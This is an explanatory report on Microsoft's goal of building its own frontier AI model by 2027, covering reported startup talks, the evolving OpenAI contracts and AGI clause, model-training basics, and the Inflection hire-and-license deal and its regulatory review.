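# Microsoft's plan to build its own frontier AI model by 2027, and the startup deals meant to help

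## The goal, the report and the terms needed to follow them

Microsoft aims to have its own artificial intelligence (AI) model that ranks with the best in the world by 2027. It already uses and sells such models, but for years it has relied on OpenAI for them. OpenAI is the laboratory that makes ChatGPT and has been Microsoft's partner since 2019. Its models run inside Copilot, Microsoft's family of AI assistants for office workers, consumers and programmers. Microsoft also offers them to customers of Azure, its cloud business, which rents out computing power and access to AI models. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chairman and chief executive, wants the company to need OpenAI less. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the laboratory DeepMind in 2010 and later the startup Inflection, is responsible for building the replacement. He joined Microsoft in March 2024 and runs Microsoft AI, or MAI, the division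 that trains the company's own models.

On 13 May 2026, Reuters reported in *Exclusive-Microsoft eyeing startup deals for life after OpenAI* that Microsoft was shopping for AI startups to prepare for a future independent of OpenAI, citing five people familiar with the matter. Three of them said purchases could help it gather talent and meet the 2027 goal. Four people said Microsoft had considered buying Cursor, a coding tool, before backing away, and three said it was in talks with Inception, a small startup with an unusual kind of language model. One person familiar with the strategy said any deals would add to the work of Suleyman's teams and others at Microsoft.

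All of these people are anonymous. The story's firm numbers concern past spending. A securities filing of 29 April showed that Microsoft had paid OpenAI $11.8 billion of a promised $13 billion, and Michael Wetter, who runs Microsoft's corporate development, testified that the company had spent more than $100 billion on OpenAI, including infrastructure and hosting. Five sources and two named targets are decent evidence that the search was real. The evidence linking it to the 2027 goal is weaker, because it comes from three people and depends on the words "could help", and nobody in the story matched a particular startup to a particular gap in Microsoft's models.

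Microsoft did little to clear this up. MT Newswires' *Microsoft Explores AI Startup Deals as It Broadens Strategy Beyond OpenAI* (2026), updated on 15 May, reports that the company declined to comment.

### Where the 2027 date comes from

Suleyman had talked publicly about building frontier models for months before he gave a target year. A frontier model is a general-purpose model about as capable as the best in existence at the time, so the standard rises whenever a rival improves. In November 2025, soon after a new contract with OpenAI lifted limits on what Microsoft could build, Suleyman announced a team to pursue superintelligence, roughly AI that surpasses people in most fields. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) quotes his estimate that the team would take "a good year or two" to produce frontier models. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed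 from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, reported a vaguer estimate of several years before the company was fully on that path.

The next statements were bolder but set no deadline. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted Suleyman as wanting Microsoft's own models to be "at the absolute frontier". OODA Loop's *Mustafa Suleyman plots AI ‘self-sufficiency’ as Microsoft loosens OpenAI ties*, a summary of a Financial Times interview, gives a longer version that adds "gigawatt-scale compute" and some of the world's best training teams. In March, Nadella reorganised Microsoft's AI work so that Suleyman could concentrate on models. Nadella and Suleyman explained the change to staff in *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, where Suleyman promised world-class models "over the next 5 years".

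The 2027 target seems to have first become public on 2 April 2026, in Suleyman's interview with Bloomberg. "Certainly by 2027, the objective is to really get to state-of-the-art," he said, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026). The Next Web's *Microsoft is quietly shopping for an OpenAI replacement* traces the target to the March memo instead, but the version Microsoft published, slightly edited for outsiders, gives only the five-year timeframe.

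Suleyman gave longer timelines in other interviews for the same product launch. In the Financial Times' *Microsoft launches 'mid-class' AI model as compute limits bite*, the mission is self-sufficiency "over the next two or three years", and his VentureBeat interview mentions a roadmap for "the next 2, 3, 4 years". Both could be consistent with the 2027 goal, since Microsoft could own one excellent model well before it could do without a supplier. But Suleyman also told the Financial Times that Microsoft would reach the state of the art "over the next few years", which makes 2027 the early end of the range he gave that week. In August, Ali Farhadi, who leads the superintelligence team, still called self-sufficiency a long-term mission in an interview with Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*.

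According to Bloomberg, the goal covers models that handle text, images and audio, and Suleyman likewise told VentureBeat that it applies "across all modalities". Neither interview makes clear which tests count or which rivals Microsoft has to match. The choice of rival matters. By Microsoft's own figures, MAI-Transcribe-1, the transcription model it launched that week, beat OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 in all 25 languages tested, but beat another OpenAI product, GPT-Transcribe, in only 15.

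Price complicates the goal further, because both March messages also list lower running costs among the aims. In November 2026, Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) advertised a coding model with 98% of the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price. A buyer might well prefer that model, even though it is not state of the art in the ordinary sense.

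It is also unclear whether Microsoft must release a model or only train one, a distinction that has mattered before. After Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, Holmes reported in *Meet MAI-1* that it was training a model large enough to compete with the best from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft unveiled a model called MAI-1 in 2025, but the Financial Times noted that in April 2026 it was still a preview that most customers could not use. The newspaper also judged that Microsoft had yet to release a language model that could compete in coding and text generation. Competing in those areas is the hard part of the goal, and both startups that Reuters named work on them.

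### How a large model is made

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its parameters, numbers that start out random and are adjusted during training. Developers first collect text, computer code and often images and sound. They split the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In pre-training, the model receives a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Software compares this prediction with the actual next token and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and how programmers tend to write code.

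Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into a product. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, which means giving the model tasks and reinforcing whatever led to a high score. This is easiest when a computer can check the result, such as whether code runs. In an interview with Semafor in June 2026, Suleyman compared Microsoft's training environments to games and described the task ahead as giving messy office work "something that has a score".

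Computing power sets the limit on all this. A common rule of thumb for the cost of pre-training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters at work on each token and D the number of tokens. Doubling both the model and the data therefore quadruples the bill. The speaker in Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), a keynote transcript, put the growth in computing used for frontier models at a trillionfold in 15 years, expected another thousandfold within a few years, and concluded that "Intelligence is now a function of compute."

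A design called a mixture of experts lets developers make a model larger without a proportional increase in computation. The model contains many sub-networks, and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. All of the model's parameters must be held in memory, but only the active parameters, the ones used for a given token, count as N in the formula. MAI-Base-2, a base model that Microsoft announced in October 2026, has 2.8 trillion total parameters, of which 80 billion (about 3%) are active for each token, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report.

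Distillation is a cheaper way to build a good model. A developer trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, and so gets some of the benefit of the other laboratory's work without repeating it. Semafor credits distillation for the free models that Chinese firms such as DeepSeek have used to follow the American laboratories. Suleyman does not allow it at Microsoft. He wrote in *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026), the June announcement of a new family of models, that Microsoft trains from scratch, without distilling from other laboratories and without "unlicensed or opaque data". The rule makes catching up slower and more expensive, but it makes a good MAI model better evidence of what Microsoft can do alone, because the model was not trained on OpenAI's outputs. It also limits what Microsoft can use from a startup, since a model or data set made from another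 laboratory's outputs would break the rule.

To show how far Microsoft is from the frontier, Reuters cited unnamed researchers who said some of the most advanced laboratories are building models of around 10 trillion parameters, up from about 1 trillion three years earlier. Models that large need expensive hardware. At one byte per parameter, storing 10 trillion parameters takes 10 terabytes, the combined memory of 125 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and running the model takes additional memory.

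However, the parameter count is a poor measure of quality. Reuters did not specify whether it meant total or active parameters, and for MAI-Base-2 the two differ by a factor of 35. The count also does not measure how much data the developers used, how good that data was or how well they did the post-training. Microsoft says that MAI-Thinking-1, a medium-sized model Suleyman announced in June, matched leading models on important software engineering tests. So Microsoft does not need 10 trillion parameters to reach its goal, but it does need the computing power to train at a scale near that of its rivals, because they can use good data and clever methods too.

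### What a startup can bring

A startup deal can supply people, a technique, data, or a product with users.

The most obvious reason to buy a startup is its people, the talent that Reuters' sources mentioned. Leading AI researchers can ask for tens of millions of dollars or more in pay, and a few of them can make a difference. Suleyman told VentureBeat that ten people had built the transcription model. According to the Financial Times, the whole superintelligence team had about 350 people in April, so even a small startup would be a noticeable addition. But people can leave after a deal, and a company can also hire them without buying their employer.

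A technique is most valuable when it is hard to copy and still works in a very large model. The second condition is harder to meet, because methods that work well in a small model often help less as the model grows, and testing them at full size is expensive. Reuters reported doubts about whether Inception's approach would work in very large models.

Data is a weaker reason to buy a whole company, since owners will often license it. Suleyman described Microsoft as "buying up the data that we need" in the months after its new contract with OpenAI, and did not mention acquiring the sellers. Data is a stronger reason to buy a company when only a working product can generate it.

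Much of the value of a product with users is the training data it can provide. When a programmer accepts, rejects or repairs a suggestion, the product can record the steps and the result, which are what post-training needs. Suleyman told Semafor that Microsoft tunes its models for its own coding tools partly by "collecting trajectories of actual use". Partly to get more such use, Microsoft told employees in some divisions that they would lose access to Claude Code, Anthropic's rival tool, and should work with Copilot. People familiar with the decision said the other motive was cost. Users also bring revenue and a market for the finished model, but these don't improve the model.

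Startups can rarely supply computing power at scale. Most young AI companies rent their chips, often from cloud businesses like Azure. Inception had raised $50 million in seed funding, about a two-thousandth of what Wetter said Microsoft had spent on OpenAI. A few startups own large clusters, such as xAI, which Elon Musk's SpaceX bought in February 2026, but such companies cost far more to buy.

Microsoft was short of computing power that spring. "We are not able to build models in the very largest scale yet," Suleyman told the Financial Times in April, adding that the capacity would arrive later in the year. Microsoft had to divide its data centres between its own research and paying customers, including OpenAI, while local opposition and shortages of equipment, power and labour slowed construction of new ones. Buying a startup could help only indirectly, by bringing in a method that gets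 more out of each chip. Suleyman already claimed such a gain for the transcription model, which Microsoft had built entirely in-house. He said it needed half the GPUs of its best competitors.

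## The contract with OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft had no frontier model of its own partly because it chose in 2019 to back OpenAI's research instead, and partly because the resulting contract limited what Microsoft could train. Much of the evidence about that choice comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026. Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission and Microsoft of helping. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of the court documents and cautioned that they are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims.

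### Why Microsoft backed OpenAI

Microsoft first saw OpenAI mainly as a customer that could make Azure look good. In 2016 it agreed to donate $50 million worth of computing over three years. A year later OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers to train a system that could beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. Microsoft declined because of the cost, and Google took the job. By January 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was complaining that OpenAI treated the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

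Scott had changed his mind by June 2019. In an email to Nadella and Bill Gates, he described becoming "very, very worried" as he worked out how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief, Amy Hood, as a good explanation of why he wanted to invest in OpenAI. Gates had doubts and, according to Nadella's deposition, wanted Microsoft to "just do our own". Nadella and Scott went ahead because they thought OpenAI's research on large language models was more promising than other approaches at the time.

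The decision was hard to reverse, because chips that Microsoft set aside for OpenAI could not train Microsoft's models. Nadella made this point at the trial in May 2026, GeekWire reported, calling the investment a "one-way door" and saying that Microsoft had taken computing away from its own AI teams. He also testified that Microsoft was outsourcing much of its core development and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI".

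He had worried about this for years. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, he wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. In the 1980s IBM let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer, and Microsoft grew rich by selling the same software to IBM's competitors.

### The agreements of 2019, 2021 and 2023

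Microsoft (2019) announced the first deal that July. It would invest $1 billion, OpenAI would move its services to Azure, the two would build supercomputing technology together, and Microsoft would become the "preferred partner" for bringing OpenAI's technology to market. Microsoft called the computing partnership exclusive in its headline, and OpenAI said the same day that it planned to license some of its technology. The investment bought Microsoft a commercial licence to that technology and an option to invest another $1 billion, according to GeekWire's documents.

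Piedmont Exedra (2026), a Californian local news site, reported Nadella's testimony that the licence was exclusive but that OpenAI kept the right to sell its own technology. So OpenAI could compete with Microsoft using the same models, and later did with ChatGPT, but another cloud company could not get the same rights. Over the three deals, Microsoft also obtained OpenAI's know-how and the right to place 20 of its own full-time employees there. Because Microsoft had put in 85% of the limited partners' money, it could also in effect veto a merger or a change of corporate structure.

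The licence was unusual in covering only OpenAI technology from before artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The 36-page 2019 contract, which became public as a trial exhibit, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to The Verge. A court or an accountant could not easily apply that definition. A later agreement reportedly added a financial test. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information that OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

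Accounts differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. Willison describes the clause as voiding Microsoft's commercial rights altogether. Piedmont Exedra, reporting on the testimony, describes a narrower limit, under which Microsoft had no claim to technology developed after AGI. OpenAI's 2019 wording, which Willison reproduces, fits the narrower version better because it offers licences to "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Even under that version, Microsoft would have been left with ageing models just as OpenAI's new ones became most valuable.

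In March 2021, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in OpenAI. It did not disclose this until January 2023, when it announced a third and much larger investment (Microsoft, 2023). It also confirmed Azure as the exclusive cloud for all of OpenAI's research, products and APIs, which let other companies' software use OpenAI's models. Each company could sell the resulting technology independently. Microsoft also said it would put OpenAI's models throughout its consumer and business products, which deepened the dependence that Nadella had worried about nine months earlier.

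Ten months later Microsoft nearly lost the people behind those models. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, learned of it 10 to 15 minutes before he did. Over the weekend it set up a subsidiary to employ OpenAI's staff and estimated that this would cost roughly $25 billion. Altman returned within days and the plan lapsed. Nadella said in his deposition that the worst outcome would have been for the staff to join a competitor, which Microsoft's licence could not have prevented.

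### The limits on Microsoft's own models

The 2019 and 2023 announcements did not mention any limits on what Microsoft could build. Those limits became public through later reporting and interviews. According to Reuters, two people familiar with the matter said the contract barred Microsoft from building a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) that could compete with OpenAI's. The Wall Street Journal reported a ban on developing AGI until 2030, according to The Decoder. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) also reports that Microsoft had agreed not to pursue AGI.

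Goldman and Kahn also report that Microsoft could not train a model that needed more than a set amount of computing. They describe the measure, FLOPS, as calculations per second, but that usually measures a chip's speed. A sensible cap on training would count total operations, the C in C ≈ 6 × N × D. With C capped, developers can still choose between a larger model (N) and more training data (D), but they cannot increase both. Better methods would still help. Neither company has published the threshold, so outsiders cannot calculate how far below the frontier it kept Microsoft.

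The evidence for the AGI ban and the computing cap is good. Suleyman, who had worked under these rules since joining Microsoft, told Goldman and Kahn on the record that "for a company of our scale, that's a big limitation". The wider ban on competing models is more doubtful because the claim depends on two anonymous sources. Holmes reported that Microsoft was already training MAI-1 in 2024 to compete with the best models, including OpenAI's, which it would hardly have done if the contract forbade every competing model. The sources may have been describing the effect of the cap, which would have made it very difficult to compete at the largest scale.

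### October 2025: freedom to build

By 2025 both companies wanted to change the contract. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a more conventional company that could raise money more easily. Michael Wetter of Microsoft testified that its approval rights covered such a change. OpenAI also wanted to reduce the 20% of revenue it paid to Microsoft, according to The Decoder. Reuters reported that OpenAI needed more computing power than Microsoft could supply. Microsoft wanted to drop the AGI clause and extend its rights beyond 2030.

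The AGI clause gave OpenAI leverage. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft was said to fear a premature declaration. The Decoder's account suggests a smaller threat, because Microsoft had to approve the method for determining whether OpenAI's systems could earn the profits set in the test. OpenAI did not have to earn those profits first. An early declaration would probably have led to a long dispute, which neither company could risk while OpenAI was trying to attract investors.

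On 28 October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced the result. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 and now included models made after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. The rights would remain exclusive until AGI. OpenAI would still decide when to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. The announcement did not name the experts or describe their test.

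The most important change for Microsoft's own models was that the company "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties". Suleyman announced the superintelligence team nine days later. He said Microsoft had to "train frontier models of all scales" with its own data and computing (Çelebi, 2025, *Microsoft gains AGI independence under new deal with OpenAI*). He described the new position to Goldman and Kahn as "best-of-both", because Microsoft could build its own systems and keep working closely with OpenAI.

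One remaining limit was that if Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone has declared it, the resulting models must stay within computing thresholds. Microsoft described these as significantly larger than the systems used to train leading models in 2025. They would hardly have mattered at first, but a fixed threshold could become restrictive if training runs grow a thousandfold in a few years, as Microsoft expects. Under this wording, a model built without OpenAI's intellectual property would be exempt, which gives Microsoft a contractual reason for Suleyman's rule of training from scratch, although he did not present it that way.

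OpenAI got its new structure. It could now develop some products with other companies, release models with downloadable parameters if they met certain criteria, and buy computing elsewhere without first offering Microsoft the business. It also committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Products sold through an API still had to run on Azure, except for those for American national security customers. The announcement did not include a lower revenue share. OpenAI would continue to pay Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, but the payments would be spread over a longer period.

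### April 2026: the end of exclusivity

For a few months both companies said that this settlement would hold. On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, it and Microsoft published a joint statement on OpenAI's website saying that nothing had changed and that Microsoft still had an exclusive licence. The companies ended that exclusivity on 27 April 2026.

Microsoft (2026) announced an amendment on 27 April that made its licence to OpenAI's models and products non-exclusive. The licence still runs through 2032. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud, but the products must appear on Azure first unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to an undisclosed total cap.

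Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes the revised contract as a trade in which Microsoft gave up the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and no longer had to share revenue from reselling them. Microsoft had been paying OpenAI 20% of what it earned from those models on Azure, according to The Decoder, which also reported that Altman and Nadella personally negotiated the changes. OpenAI gained access to customers who use Amazon's or Google's cloud. Microsoft could benefit from those sales too, as a large shareholder in OpenAI.

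Many readers thought the amendment ended the AGI clause. The payments to Microsoft now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Quartz (2026) interpreted to mean that Microsoft need not assess whether OpenAI has reached AGI, and Willison drew the same conclusion. They are probably right about money and finished models. The quoted phrase applies only to the revenue share, but the October agreement had already extended the licence for models past AGI, and Microsoft no longer has any exclusivity to lose. The clause may still apply to Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods, because the companies had agreed in October that this access would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI, and the April announcement did not mention it.

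The table lists the main terms. The first column combines the three early deals because the start date of the limits on Microsoft's models is not public.

| | 2019 to 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models | Exclusive licence, but only to technology from before AGI | Through 2032, including models after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
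| Microsoft's own models | No AGI, and a reported cap on training computation | Free to pursue AGI; thresholds apply if it uses OpenAI's property | No change announced |
| Where OpenAI may sell | Azure hosts all its products | API products on Azure, with few exceptions; others on any cloud | Any cloud, normally Azure first |
| Where OpenAI may buy computing | Azure only | Any supplier, plus a promise to buy $250 billion from Azure | Any supplier; Azure remains the main one |
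| Revenue share | Each pays the other, reportedly 20% | OpenAI pays until the panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft pays nothing |

### What Microsoft spent and what it owns

Microsoft promised OpenAI $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz's (2026) report on the trial. By late April 2026 it had paid $11.8 billion of that $13 billion. Wetter's figure of more than $100 billion is Microsoft's total spending on the partnership up to the end of June 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *Microsoft spent over $100 billion on OpenAI partnership* (2026). Subtracting the full $13 billion leaves at least $87 billion for data centres and hosting.

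Those two kinds of spending carry different risks. If OpenAI had failed, Microsoft could have lost its investment, but it could have rented out many of the data centres or used them to train its own models. The timing was still a risk because, Wetter said, Microsoft had to build much of the infrastructure before OpenAI paid for any services. The payments have since become large, and Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, put OpenAI's contribution at $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026.

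In return for its investment, Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, down from 32.5% before OpenAI's latest funding rounds. The stake was worth about $135 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for OpenAI. By the end of March 2026, OpenAI's valuation had risen to $852 billion. At an unchanged 27%, Microsoft's stake would have been worth $230 billion, though selling new shares to other investors normally reduces the percentage. Nadella testified that Microsoft had aimed for a return of $92 billion. The investment has done very well on paper, but Microsoft has a minority stake and no board seat, so it cannot decide what OpenAI trains next.

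### Did Microsoft need its own model?

Under its contract with OpenAI, Microsoft could have gone without a frontier model of its own for years. Its licence lasts five years beyond the 2027 target and covers the models OpenAI sells. The October 2025 terms also preserved Microsoft's rights to the models' architecture, their weights (the trained parameters), the software that runs them and the code for fine-tuning, or adapting them with further training. These let Microsoft run a finished OpenAI model on its own machines and adjust it for Copilot. Since April 2026, Microsoft has also not had to share the revenue from reselling OpenAI's models on Azure. To train an equally good model from scratch, Microsoft has to pay for pre-training that OpenAI has already done.

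That is a strong case against hurrying, at least for products, but a weaker one if Microsoft wants to be able to make such models itself. Under the October terms, research property includes the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, as well as models it intends only for research or internal use. Microsoft's rights to this property end by 2030. If OpenAI kept its strongest model for its own researchers in 2031, Microsoft would have no claim to it under those terms, even with two years left on the main licence.

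Access to methods is also of little use without people who can apply them. A team that is already training large models can learn from OpenAI while the rights last, but one that starts in 2030 would begin just as they ran out. How much Suleyman's team is learning from OpenAI is not public. His ban on distillation rules out training on OpenAI's outputs, but he has not said whether it also rules out using OpenAI's methods.

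The loss of exclusivity also gives Microsoft a commercial reason to build its own model. Until April 2026, a business that wanted to buy OpenAI's models from a large cloud company had to use Azure. Now Amazon can offer them too, and Microsoft has to compete on price, service or its other software. A good Microsoft model would give customers a reason to choose Azure, since Amazon could not license it from OpenAI. Microsoft is now close to the position Nadella feared in 2022, with OpenAI free to sell the same technology to Microsoft's rivals.

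Microsoft also has little control over the models it receives from OpenAI. It can fine-tune them, but OpenAI chooses their size and design, which determine much of the cost of running them. Microsoft might prefer a smaller model for summarising meetings or completing spreadsheets. Reducing costs this way is a good reason to train models in-house, but it doesn't require a frontier model, so it does little to justify the 2027 goal.

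The public terms don't specify whether Microsoft may keep running the models it already has when the licence ends, at the end of 2032. If it may, its products would continue to work but would fall behind as OpenAI and others released better models. Otherwise, Microsoft would have to replace every OpenAI model in its products by then. It could negotiate an extension, as it did in 2025, but it would have less to offer. In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure and relied heavily on Azure. OpenAI has since completed the restructuring and can sell through other clouds.

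Microsoft could license models from another laboratory instead. That would keep Copilot running after 2032, but the new supplier could also raise its prices or sell to Microsoft's competitors. Having its own model would let Microsoft refuse a bad offer, even if it never replaced OpenAI completely. The model would have to be good enough for customers to accept, and Microsoft would need it well before the licence expired. Even Suleyman's optimistic schedule allowed about two years from the lifting of the AGI ban to a state-of-the-art model, and he has also given longer estimates. The contract does not set 2027 as a deadline, but aiming for that year leaves time for one or two failed attempts.

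## Inflection and Ai2: hiring researchers without buying a company

In March 2024, Microsoft began hiring people who could train large models, more than a year and a half before its contract with OpenAI allowed it to pursue AGI. It hired most of the staff of Inflection, the startup Suleyman ran, and paid the company about $650 million without buying it. In spring 2026, it hired at least ten people from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. Both groups had already trained their own language models, which few people outside the largest laboratories have done.

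### The Inflection deal

Suleyman founded Inflection in March 2022 with Karén Simonyan, its chief scientist, and Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist who sat on Microsoft's board. The company trained its own models and used them in Pi, a free chatbot meant as a friendly, emotionally intelligent companion. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion in cash and cloud credit from backers including Microsoft and Nvidia, at a valuation of $4 billion.

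Pi never became a major chatbot. In March 2024, Inflection said more than a million people used it each day. But the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British regulator that later reviewed the deal, found that Pi had a very small share of British visits to chatbots and that Inflection had not raised or sustained its user numbers as many competitors had. Suleyman had originally wanted to build a more ambitious product, an AI "chief of staff" to manage a person's work and private life, according to Robison (2024), in *Why Microsoft’s surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection*. That would have taken a lot more time and money.

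On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that Suleyman would run a new division, Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as its chief scientist. Most of Inflection's 70 employees went with them. Robison reports that Nadella had told Sam Altman of OpenAI only the day before, although the talks with Suleyman had apparently gone on for months.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) is the best public record of how the deal worked, though most of the sums have been removed. Microsoft made job offers only after Inflection and its shareholders had agreed to waive any claim against it for recruiting the staff. It then hired people individually. It also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, enlarged an existing line of credit to the startup and lifted restrictions on how Inflection could spend it. Some of the engineers who had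 moved to Microsoft would help Inflection keep its systems running for a transition period.

Microsoft also acquired access to computing clusters, which the CMA's published text does not describe. Inflection had worked with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave on what it called one of the largest clusters in the world, so these may be the same machines. If so, the deal gave Microsoft access to scarce chips as well as staff.

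Bloomberg's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff* breaks the price down into $620 million for the licence and about $30 million for the waiver. Citing one anonymous source, Hu and Varghese report in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* that Inflection used the licence fee to pay Greylock, Dragoneer and some other investors 1.5 times what they had put in. At that rate, $650 million would cover about $433 million of investment, a third of what Inflection raised in June 2023 alone, so the fee could not have repaid everyone. Hoffman nevertheless wrote that all of Inflection's investors would have "a good outcome", and said he expected further gains.

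Those gains depended on a company that had lost nearly all its staff. Inflection kept Pi, its models and its intellectual property, appointed Sean White chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses, partly through Azure. In March 2024 Steven Weber, a Berkeley professor who has received research funding from Microsoft, predicted that Inflection would become "a shell of its former self". In August the company said it would limit free use of Pi to save computing power and let users export their conversations.

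Microsoft told the CMA that it had not wanted to buy Inflection because it already had Copilot and did not need a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this explanation "to an extent" but also pointed to other motives, which the CMA removed from the published decision.

### Why merger law can miss such a deal

Arrangements like this one are often called reverse acqui-hires, or hire-and-license deals. The company hires a startup's staff and pays to license its technology, but does not buy its shares. In an ordinary acqui-hire, the company buys the startup itself, mainly for its staff.

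In the United States, companies must notify regulators before large mergers, and the threshold in 2024 was $119.5 million. Microsoft paid more than five times that for Inflection's licence and waiver. But the American Action Forum, a policy institute, explains that companies must notify only when they buy voting securities or assets. A startup cannot sell its employees, who instead resign and sign new contracts. Under a non-exclusive licence, the startup still owns its technology and can license it to others, so lawyers can argue that no asset has changed hands.

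American rules forbid companies to structure a merger to avoid notification, and regulators can investigate a deal even if nobody reported it, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). But regulators may hear of an unreported deal only after the staff have moved. By then it is hard to reverse, because there is no subsidiary to sell and a regulator can hardly order 70 engineers back to their old jobs.

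The licence fee in such a deal also seems to compensate the startup's investors, who would otherwise hold shares in a company that had lost its team and have every reason to go to court. Microsoft said it needed the licence so that its new employees could use what they knew without being sued. That is a sensible precaution, but $620 million is a high price for models whose makers are leaving, and the CMA thought that AI technology soon loses its value without a capable team to develop it.

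### The British decision

The CMA opened its formal investigation on 16 July 2024. To review the deal, it had to establish that Microsoft had acquired an "enterprise", which British law defines as the activities of a business or part of them. Microsoft argued that it had only hired people. It said that each employee had chosen to resign and accept an individual offer, that no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted, and that some people had stayed or gone elsewhere. It also said that Inflection still owned its products and could decide what to do with them. On this view, Microsoft had obtained "bare assets" of the kind any growing company finds on the open market.

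The CMA gave more weight to the outcome than to the legal form. Microsoft had gained almost all of Inflection's team and the right to use its technology, and the team had continued its consumer AI work inside Microsoft. Recruiting the same number of engineers one at a time would not have given Microsoft a group that already had projects, shared know-how and ways of working, and could start at once. The CMA concluded that hiring a team with relevant know-how may amount to acquiring an enterprise "even without further assets".

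The deal also had to be large enough in Britain for the CMA to review it. Inflection's revenue there was below the threshold, so the CMA measured shares of web visits to chatbots in February 2024 instead. It counted ChatGPT's visits as Microsoft's because it judged that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy, and found that Microsoft and Inflection had a combined share of 60% to 70%. Inflection contributed at most five percentage points, but any increase in Microsoft's share was enough to meet the test.

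The CMA established that it could act, then cleared the deal on 4 September. Pi had too few users to put much pressure on Copilot and ChatGPT, and competitors could copy its emotional style if users came to value it. Inflection's plans to sell models to businesses were at an early stage, and none of the potential customers identified a feature that made its models more attractive than the established alternatives.

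Inflection was a weak competitor, but the CMA found that Pi's general intelligence and accuracy were broadly comparable to those of many competing chatbots at the time of the deal. A company of about 70 people had trained a respectable model, even if it could not find enough users for it. That is good evidence that Microsoft was paying for researchers with real know-how.

### The American response

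In June 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating whether Microsoft had designed the deal to gain control of Inflection without a merger review. It had subpoenaed both companies for documents going back two years, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Redmond Channel Partner (2024). Microsoft said it was confident that it had met its reporting obligations. Neowin's *The FTC has reportedly started an antitrust probe of Microsoft's deal* includes the company's statement that it made the hires to build a team that could accelerate Copilot. Fortune (2024) reported that by July the FTC was also asking about Amazon's deal with Adept, another startup.

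The agency later widened its questions to much of Microsoft's business. Fortune (2025) reported in March that about a third of the questions concerned AI, and that the FTC worried Microsoft had cancelled some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI and so removed a potential competitor. Nadella testified the following year that Microsoft took computing away from its own AI teams, which gives that worry some support.

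According to a January 2026 news report carried by LexisNexis, regulators had scrutinised several hire-and-license deals but had not reversed any. The practice had spread by then, and Nvidia had just agreed to license chip technology from the startup Groq and hire its chief executive.

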